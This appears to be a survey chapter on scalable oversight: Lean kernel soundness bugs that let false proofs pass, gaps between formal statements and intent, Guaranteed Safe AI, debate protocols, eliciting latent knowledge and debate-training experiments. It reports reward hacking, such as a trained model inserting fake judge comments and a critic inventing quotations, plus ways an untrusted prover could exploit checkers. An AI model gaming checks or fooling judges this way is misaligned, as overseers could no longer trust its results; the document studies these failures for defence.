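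1. The theorem has the form "if A, then B", so the proof must be a function. The word "fun" introduces one.
2. The function receives a proof of "p and q" and names it h. The first part, h.left, is a proof of p, and the second part, h.right, is a proof of q.
3. The function returns the pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩. A proof of "q and p" needs a proof of q followed by a proof of p, and the pair contains exactly these.
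4. The function therefore has the form that the theorem requires, and the kernel accepts it.

If the author had written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ at the end, the first part would prove p instead of q, and the kernel would reject the theorem.

Authors seldom write such proofs out in full. The "grind" command can find this one automatically, but the kernel still checks the result, so a bug in "grind" can't make a false theorem pass. In *Lecture 14*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and consider it a natural fit for mathematics written with AI.

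If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof, however capable the prover is. This guarantee requires no coin tosses, second debater or cryptographic assumption. Because the kernel checks every step, it can also handle long chains in which every step must hold, which the later debate protocols handle badly. Completeness is more limited, because an honest prover must find and write out a complete formal proof, and some true statements have no proof from the usual axioms.

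### Axioms and the compiler

Every proof starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third concerns treating related objects as equal. An author can add others, including one that asserts the theorem itself. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* demonstrates with the theorem 2 = 2. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a user can spot both.

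Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list matters. The security company found a mismatch between the definition and the compiled version of a Lean function for extracting part of a text. Given an extremely distant starting position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so the researchers could combine the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

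The kernel had no bug in this case. The false proof depended on a fourth axiom, which states that the compiled code gives the right result. This axiom appeared in Lean's list. A user who accepts such an axiom has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

### Bugs in the kernel

A more serious case came in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. The disproof had no extra axioms and no "sorry", but it was invalid.

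Lean's creator explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Proof authors can define new data types, and a definition may include a parameter it never uses. In certain definitions, the kernel dropped such parameters without checking them, so an author could put an invalid expression there and derive a contradiction. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

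A second checker, nanoda, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the disproof. It did check the place that the kernel missed, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression hidden from the kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel bug could also be exploited against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors.

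In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that Lean puts too much into its kernel. Paulson created Isabelle, a rival system, and acknowledges that it has had such bugs too. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps against deliberate attacks, but an attacker who knows both programs can look for a bug in each that can be exploited together.

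A better protection is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a kernel, con-leche, that cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler, which may have bugs. To reduce this risk, the developers translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Since October 2026, users have been able to run the official kernel and four others with a single command.

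In November, mathematicians used con-leche on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026), who supervised con-leche's development, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about current agents, but an oversight protocol for a large capability gap must also work against a system that tries to exploit such bugs unasked.

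Checking a Lean proof can be dangerous because the file may contain programs that run while the computer processes it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns that AI-written code could in theory delete all of a user's files. Buzzard therefore runs such code in a sandbox, and Lean's new checking command does the same by default.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?

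A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what a person had in mind. AMU's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns students that a proof can pass the checker and still prove the wrong theorem.

Xena gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

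Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author had allowed only exponents divisible by 4. The statement would then be true and fairly easy to prove, since Fermat proved the case n = 4. But someone who read only the theorem's name would think the whole problem was solved.

A theorem can also be true because its conditions are impossible to meet. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes. The assumptions of a long technical theorem may contradict each other in a similar way, and the kernel will accept the theorem.

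If a developer rewards a system for theorems that have convincing names and pass the proof checker, a strong system may learn to write statements whose weakness people overlook. People can avoid this by settling the statement in advance. Contributors to Lean's Zulip Chat Archive recommend putting it in a separate file that uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose contents people have reviewed. Comparator can then confirm that the system has proved exactly that statement.

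### What people had to check in 2026

People needed to read very little of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, which mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers.

The agents also had to define much harder objects, such as modular curves, and they proved 29,511 theorems along the way. None of these definitions can make the final statement weaker, because it doesn't mention them. Some of the lemmas the agents proposed were false. One agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a particular case. Such mistakes waste time, but they can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel won't accept a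 proof of a false lemma.

The platform that the agents used checked each theorem separately, taking the ones it depended on for granted. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled everything as a single project. They confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms, derived Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from it, and ran the checking tools comparator and nanoda. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* also quotes Buzzard, who reviewed the code and confirmed that the proof needs no further assumptions. Few outsiders can repeat such a check without help. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so he compiled the code on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

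Anthropic warns that its versions of several famous theorems cover only the cases this proof needed, so anyone who wants to use the intermediate results has more to read. Nobody has refereed the code as mathematics, and it isn't readable as an explanation of why the theorem is true.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because its statement is very long. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and simple groups are the ones that can't be broken down further. The theorem lists all the finite ones: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

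To understand what they proved, a reader needs the definition of every group on the list. According to Xena, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right.

This evidence is better at exposing some mistakes than others. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a formal version of the theorem, which states that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left out a real sporadic group, that group would be a counterexample, and no proof could exist. But if a definition covered groups that don't belong to the family, this version of the theorem would still be true, and easier to prove. People have to read the definitions to rule this out.

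The work also revealed problems that human referees had missed. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy differences from the published proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a flaw in one published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and their proof takes a different route.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. Both proofs have Lean versions. The theorem implies that no calculation with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. A reader has to check how the formal statement defines the permanent and the allowed calculations. For example, if the definition left out multiplication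 by constants, it would allow fewer calculations, and proving that none of them computes the permanent would be easier.

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. According to Xena, about 45% came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader could wrongly assume that any result that comes with Lean code has been checked in Lean.

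OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of mistake, but three cases are too few to measure how much more reliable the checked papers are. When Xena published its post in November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers.

The same question arose in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also include a theorem that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean-checked proof doesn't cover.

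The amount of unread formal mathematics is growing quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but expect lasting damage if people do it badly. In an oversight protocol, a badly chosen definition could affect every later statement that uses it, even though the proof checker's kernel would accept each proof.

### Programs

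Formal proofs can also show that a program behaves correctly. The user then needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries before it was proved, but most programs have no complete specification, so someone has to write one.

Even a program that sorts a list of numbers shows how easily a specification can leave something out.

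| Specification | A program that meets it without sorting |
|---|---|
| The output is in increasing order | Always return an empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | Return 1, 2, 3, and so on |
| It also contains the same numbers, each equally often | None |

The last specification is correct, but it still allows a program that takes a century to finish. It also allows one that sends the list to someone else, unless the language prevents this.

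Some useful programs have short specifications. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib to Lean. It then proved the code correct for every possible input, which testing cannot do. The central requirement is that compressing a file and decompressing it returns the original. This requirement alone doesn't ensure that the compressed file is smaller.

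Verification tools without a small kernel are harder to trust. Alive2, one such tool, tries to prove that a compiler's changes to a program preserve its behavior. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii looked for cases where Alive2 accepts a change that it should reject. Real compilers make too few mistakes to provide enough test cases, so they generated random functions, altered them slightly, and kept the pairs that gave different results to check whether Alive2 rejected them.

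Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, suggests using verification in AI safety to secure the software on which safety depends and to formalise mathematical results about safety. Securing this software could help with the rewinding protocols, which fail if the prover can leave its virtual machine or keep a hidden memory. A proof about the virtual machine doesn't require understanding the model that runs inside it.

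### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues extended this approach to the physical world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. It may include probabilities.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

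Suppose an AI system drives a cart in a warehouse, and the specification is that the cart never hits a wall. In the world model, the cart moves at no more than 2 metres per second, slows down by at least 1 metre per second every second when braking, takes at most 0.1 seconds to react, and measures distances to within 0.1 metres. The braking distance is then at most 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. The cart travels up to 0.2 metres before it starts to brake, and its measurement may be 0.1 metres too high. If the cart always brakes when the measured distance is 2.4 metres, it can't hit the wall.

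The verifier only has to show that the controller always brakes in time, however the AI system plans its route. The same guarantee would therefore hold for a far more capable system, provided that the system can't bypass the controller or change the conditions the model describes.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. It aimed to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in particular settings, such as an electricity grid.

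*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the more ambitious claim that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Finding a proof may require great intelligence, but checking one doesn't, so people can use a powerful AI without trusting it. Even a superintelligence can't find a valid proof of a false statement, or do what is physically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having AI extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a program can verify. Computer chips would run only code that came with a proof that it met the required conditions.

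### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson rejected the stronger claims. His basic objection is that a proof is about symbols, not the world they describe. If the warehouse floor is wet and the cart decelerates at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 metres to stop and hits the wall, even though every step of the proof is correct.

He also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a program could derive what a new molecule does in a human body. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help, since an AI able to do so might already be dangerous.

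Supporters reply that the framework was never meant to provide certainty about the world, since Dalrymple and colleagues define its guarantee relative to a world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by their co-author Ammann, argues that useful guarantees don't need a complete model of the world.

An inaccurate model can still be safe to use if its errors are on the cautious side. If the designers assume that the cart slows down by only 0.5 metres per second every second, its braking distance is 4 metres. Braking at a measured distance of 4.4 metres then prevents a collision on the wet floor too, without an exact model of friction. But the cart works more slowly, and in some warehouses it might have no room to move at all.

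This reply works when engineers know a safe limit for everything that matters. They can measure how well a cart brakes, but nobody knows a comparable limit on how much a persuasive message might change what people do. A developer could prove that the simple program running a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The proof wouldn't show that the list is complete, and a capable system might design a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

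Proofs about probabilities also depend on the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million if the model is right, and experts give the model a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. Without further information about what happens in that case, the best overall bound is slightly above 1%. A better model could lower this figure much more than a better proof could. A kernel can check the proof but not the model, so someone has to compare the model with the actual machine and its surroundings, and repeat the comparison whenever any of these changes.

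## Gaps in computing power, in knowledge and in intuition

Most theorems about oversight describe a judge who lacks only computing time and could work out the answer alone with enough of it. A person overseeing a much stronger system may also lack facts or concepts. More computing time can't reveal, for example, that a proof about a warehouse cart relies on a wrong figure for the floor's friction. The system may also have a reliable sense of the answer that it can't break down into reasons.

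One example of each gap will serve for the rest of this section:

- A long calculation. An AI system works out the loads on a bridge in a million multiplications. An engineer could do any of them, but at ten seconds each they would take about 2,800 hours.
- An unpublished measurement. A laboratory has found that a new alloy melts at 870 °C, and the system has read the laboratory's notes. The judge hasn't, and no amount of thought will produce the figure.
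- A diagnosis at a glance. The system looks at a lung scan and reports a disease. It is right about 96% of such scans, but it can't say what in the image led to the answer.

### What people contribute at the last step

In the debate theorems, the judge's knowledge enters through the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the problems that prover-estimator debate covers in terms of a checking procedure M, which can put questions to the oracle O. The right answer to a question x is "yes" exactly when there is a written argument y, of limited length, for which

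Mᴼ(x, y) = 1

A matching condition applies to the answer "no". Whether an answer is correct therefore depends partly on human judgement. If people wrongly believe that the alloy melts at 950 °C, an answer that follows from that belief counts as correct. A protocol extends people's judgement to questions that would take them too long to answer themselves, but it doesn't correct that judgement.

This is harmless for the bridge, where each final question is a multiplication that a person or a calculator can answer. For the alloy, a debate helps if it leads to something the judge can look up. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function and cites a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different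 version of the library. The judge then only has to check the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

Similarly, the judge could call the laboratory or have someone melt a sample. If neither is possible, the debaters can quote the notes, but the judge can't tell a real quotation from an invented one.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so the experiments may have made some protocols look better than they are.

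### What the AI system must be able to answer

Prover-estimator debate rewards an honest Alice only if her way of splitting the question meets a provability condition. The condition requires a single strategy that, on all but a small fraction of questions, correctly answers the main question and every subclaim at every level, and supplies the right evidence for the final human judgements.

The condition is strict. Three rounds of splitting, with five parts per split, produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subclaims. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets all of them right on only about 21% of questions.

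The condition applies to a particular way of splitting a question, so a system may meet it with one split and fail with another. Alice needs only one split that works. In the prime-number example, the system can answer for each step of the fast test but can't identify which interval contains a factor.

The bridge calculation meets the condition because the system can do every multiplication. The alloy example also meets it because the system knows the figure, and the difficulty there is with the oracle. The diagnosis does not meet it because the system knows the final answer but has no subclaims that lead to it. If the system makes some up, such as "the shadow has an irregular edge", they may be false or may not imply the disease.

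In its outline of a safety case for debate, UK AISI accepts that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples, and that this limits the questions debate can answer. Even where a step-by-step argument exists, teaching a model to turn what it has learned into that argument may make training much longer. Prover-estimator debate rejects claims the prover can't support, even if they are true. In medicine, for example, a patient may suffer if the judge rejects a correct diagnosis.

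The judge can still use the system's track record. If biopsies confirmed 960 of its last 1,000 diagnoses, the judge can rely on that figure without understanding any of the diagnoses. But like a trained verifier's record, this record doesn't cover new conditions, such as a new type of scanner, or a system that answers honestly except about one patient. And many of the questions people most want to ask a powerful system, such as whether a ten-year plan is safe, have no test equivalent to a biopsy.

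### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

People also make mistakes on questions that they are able to judge. Independent mistakes do little harm if enough people answer each question and the majority decides. When each person has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of 25 people is wrong about once in 2,700 questions. But if each person is right 80% of the time and everyone misunderstands the same 20% of questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no matter how many people answer. A developer who measured only individual accuracy couldn't tell the two groups apart.

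Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. If the answers of any two people have correlation r, and a single answer has variance σ², the average of n answers has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Asking more people shrinks the second term but not the first. With r = 0.1, the average of a million answers is no more precise than the average of ten independent ones.

UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training and worries about systematic ones. Training can make systematic errors matter more, because a system rewarded for convincing people will learn which false claims they accept. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the remaining mistakes will be those reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make the same mistakes, since they share weights, data and training methods. Ten favourable reports from copies of one model may therefore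 provide little more evidence than one. The same paper argues that debate has no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what a protocol could do if people are mostly right but nobody knows where they are wrong. He assumes that they answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, when the questions come from some distribution μ. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it, with three additional rules:

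1. Before the debate, Bob chooses a test that marks certain questions as suspect.
2. The test may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the protocol puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Bob can therefore do as much damage as the worst possible set of human errors of that size. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive those errors.

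In the earlier example, the claim rests on 66 of 99 papers, and Bob has to overturn 17 to win. If μ consists of one question about each paper and ε is 5%, he can change only four answers. But if μ contains 10,000 questions on all sorts of subjects, including these 99, the same ε lets him change 500 answers. He can then change all 99, and Alice loses however good her evidence is.

The researcher Wei Dai raised this objection in a comment on Irving's post, using computer programs instead of papers. If the question is whether a particular program ever stops, Bob can mark every question relevant to that program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs.

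Developers could instead define μ as the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe these questions, but people's error rate on them may be far higher than on ordinary ones. Suppose people err on only the 1% of ordinary questions that contain a certain misleading phrase. A debater that learns to use the phrase in half of its questions raises the error rate to 50%.

Bob's test is also too large to write down. Irving suggests questioning a saved copy of Bob instead, as in cross-examination, and trying the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to work out in advance where Bob will want to object, which could be very hard.

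Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no known answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing". The resulting safety margin is the largest that still allows useful work, and it may be smaller than developers need.

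Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. Tired people make mostly random mistakes, while people manipulated by a system make predictable ones, and a single ε doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

The bridge calculation would also fail under Irving's rule if people checked the multiplications, because Bob would need to change only one answer in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. Their July 2026 paper still leaves systematic human error as an open problem. The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million, has asked for a version of prover-estimator debate in which Bob can block questions that exploit human bias.

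### Eliciting latent knowledge

If the AI system alone knows the alloy's melting point, the judge needs a way to get that knowledge from it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with a story about a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these stop a thief, while others let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos look the same, but to predict the second one correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft. Ordinary debate may not help, because one debater can say that the diamond is safe and the other that a picture is blocking the camera, and the video fits both claims.

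Developers could add a reporter, a second part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor places the diamond and puts that into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

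The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever people are right. In the case of the picture, the translator's answer is "no" and the simulator's is "yes". For the alloy, the translator gives 870 °C, while the simulator gives the figure a metallurgist would guess from published work. If people label even a few training cases wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

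An honest reporter would also help with the lung scan, since it only has to state what the model has detected and doesn't have to explain how.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. One researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, and another tries to describe a plausible situation in which the training produces a simulator. One such situation is enough to reject the method, so a counterexample doesn't mean that the method would usually fail.

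| Training method | Why it might help | How a dishonest reporter could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool observers, and labels the results | The person knows which of 100 software weaknesses they used, and an observer may not think of it | It checks for all 100, but misses attacks that use physics unknown to people |
| AI assistants, perhaps trained by debate, teach people more | People can label harder cases | The predictor may learn things faster than assistants can teach them |
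| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating should be simpler than simulating a whole person | With a large enough predictor, translating is more complicated |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quick if the training cases need little reasoning |
| Compare answers across similar cases | Two nearly identical thefts, only one of them visible, may expose a simulator | It plans its answers to look consistent |

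They found the penalty for slow reporters more promising than the simpler ideas, because they couldn't rule out that honesty is the quickest strategy on some set of training cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that received an honourable mention in a contest for further ideas. It rewards reporters whose answers differ between a real and a faked scene that look identical on camera. A simulator gives the same answer to both. But a reporter could also earn this reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference, such as the time of day.

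The forum post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* objects to the second row of the table. It points out that Christiano and colleagues assume debate works as intended and then reject it only because it may need too much computing power. The post argues that someone who cares about the diamond should pay for a vault that uses debate to choose its actions, even at five times the price.

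Christiano and colleagues require a method to take only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards. They expect strong incentives to build the system that needs less computation if it works well. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one that only predicts the shape. Needing more computation doesn't make debate impossible, but nobody knows whether it would take five times as much or five million times as much. For knowledge such as what a doctor uses to make a diagnosis at a glance, the increase could be very large.

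In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. None of the methods in their report passed the test they had set, and the contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says that they don't know how to do direct translation. The Alignment Project wants to fund work on a different way to learn about a model without following its reasoning. This approach uses "heuristic arguments" about the model's behaviour, which a machine could check even if people couldn't understand them. The arguments would support careful estimates, but without the certainty of a proof.

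### Imitative generalisation

Another approach is to write down what a model has learned, so that people can use it themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new ones stand on grass. A neural network may learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, a rule that fits the labelled photographs perfectly but fails on the new ones. A person would find this rule absurd, even without knowing what a husky is.

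The scheme uses people's sense of what is plausible:

1. A program searches for a text z that explains how to label the photographs.
2. People judge how plausible z is, and how likely each known label would be if z were true. Models learn to imitate these judgements, because the search needs too many of them for people to supply.
3. The program keeps the text with the highest score.
4. People use that text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate them.

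If D is the set of labelled photographs x with labels y, the score is

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over D

Suppose people give "a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" a probability of 1 in 10 and "anything on a white background" 1 in 10,000. If both fit the photographs equally well, the first scores higher by the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9 points. Evidence can still outweigh this prior. If the second description gave each of 1,000 labels a probability of 91%, and the first gave each 90%, the second would gain about 11 points and score higher overall.

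The final model only has to imitate people's judgments of photographs like those in its training sample. People now handle the step from snow to grass, where the original network went wrong.

For the alloy, z would include the laboratory's figure. People might find 870 °C and 950 °C equally plausible, so the score would favour the true figure only if that figure helped them predict other results they already had. Barnes notes that developers can also train models on questions that nobody can answer yet but an experiment could settle, such as the alloy's melting point.

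The diagnosis is harder to write down. Barnes doubts that people could match unconscious pattern recognition by looking for features they can describe in words. She compares the task to giving a blind person written instructions for classifying photographs pixel by pixel. Instead, z could be a neural network with a description attached to each part, such as "detects ears" or "detects a fluffy coat". People could then use the network's detectors without knowing how they work. The descriptions might be false, since a snow detector labelled "husky" fits the training photographs as well as a real husky detector. People would have to notice that the detector responds without any sign of ears, a tail or fur.

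*Notes on Learning the Prior* raises a difficulty with the first term of the score. A person can label one photograph using only the relevant part of z, but to judge how plausible z is, they have to consider all of it, and z may be as long as a library. Judging each claim separately doesn't solve this. For 1,000 claims that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004% if they are independent, and 99% if they are either all true or all false.

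Irving thought z would probably end up containing something like the weights of the original network. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he saw two remaining possibilities. A simplified version that people can understand might be accurate enough for its errors to stay within safety margins. Otherwise, something like eliciting latent knowledge would have to work, and developers could restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

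Christiano and colleagues also object that the text that gives the best predictions might not mention diamonds or thieves, just as a description of every atom in a room doesn't mention the furniture. People could use such a text to predict the video but not to say whether the diamond was there, so they would again need a translator. They might recognise the right translation once they saw it, but Christiano and colleagues want to be able to say how they would recognise it.

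Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. She suggests that debate could help people consult a very long z. The two methods would then cover different gaps, because z would supply the missing knowledge and debate would reduce the time people need to use it.

The table applies each approach to the three examples.

| Approach | Long calculation | Unpublished measurement | Diagnosis at a glance |
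|---|---|---|---|
| Debate under the 2018 rules | Works if the honest debater can find any error | Works if the judge can look the figure up | Fails unless the debaters can find reasons |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Works, because a debater can write out every step | Works if the judge can look the figure up | Fails, because there is no usable record |
| Prover-estimator debate and the October 2026 protocol | Work badly, because every step must hold | Work if the judge can look the figure up | Reject the answer, even when it is right |
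| Single-prover protocols | Work, without human judgement | Work if the judge can look the figure up | Fail, because there is no computation that people can specify |
| Trained verifiers | Work on average, with no bound for new attacks | Fail unless the verifier has the figure | May work on average, if there are known answers to train on |
| Formal proof | Works, and the kernel checks every step | Fails unless someone supplies the figure as an assumption | Fails, because there is nothing to prove it from |
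| Eliciting latent knowledge | Unnecessary | Would work with an honest reporter, which nobody can guarantee | Would work with an honest reporter, which nobody can guarantee |
| Imitative generalisation | Unnecessary | Could work if the figure helps people predict known results | Could work if words or a labelled network can convey the pattern |

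## Experiments with weaker judges

Some debate theorems hold for any capability gap between the judge and the debaters, but experimenters can only test gaps that exist among available models and people. They usually have a stronger model argue and a weaker model or a person judge, on questions with known answers, and count how often the judge is right. They compare debate with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help, and consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Many experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half of the time.

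### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts provide the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. One model played both debaters, solving a problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her.

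When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. For example, she inserted comments made to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob trained alongside her, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

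| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. The gain at the peak was only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the fact that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Avoiding a collapse matters because a developer who has no answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

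The capability gap was also small. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems alone, so the best debate-trained model finished only eight points ahead of it. To widen the gap, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to fool, and Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice was allowed to reply to Bob, her accuracy recovered almost to its level with the normal judge and no reply.

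These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. They still see his behaviour as a drawback, because a word limit that prevents tricks may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

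In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong, and he improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying her answers correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well, so his difficulty was in convincing the judge. A debate theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the judge decides the last claim correctly.

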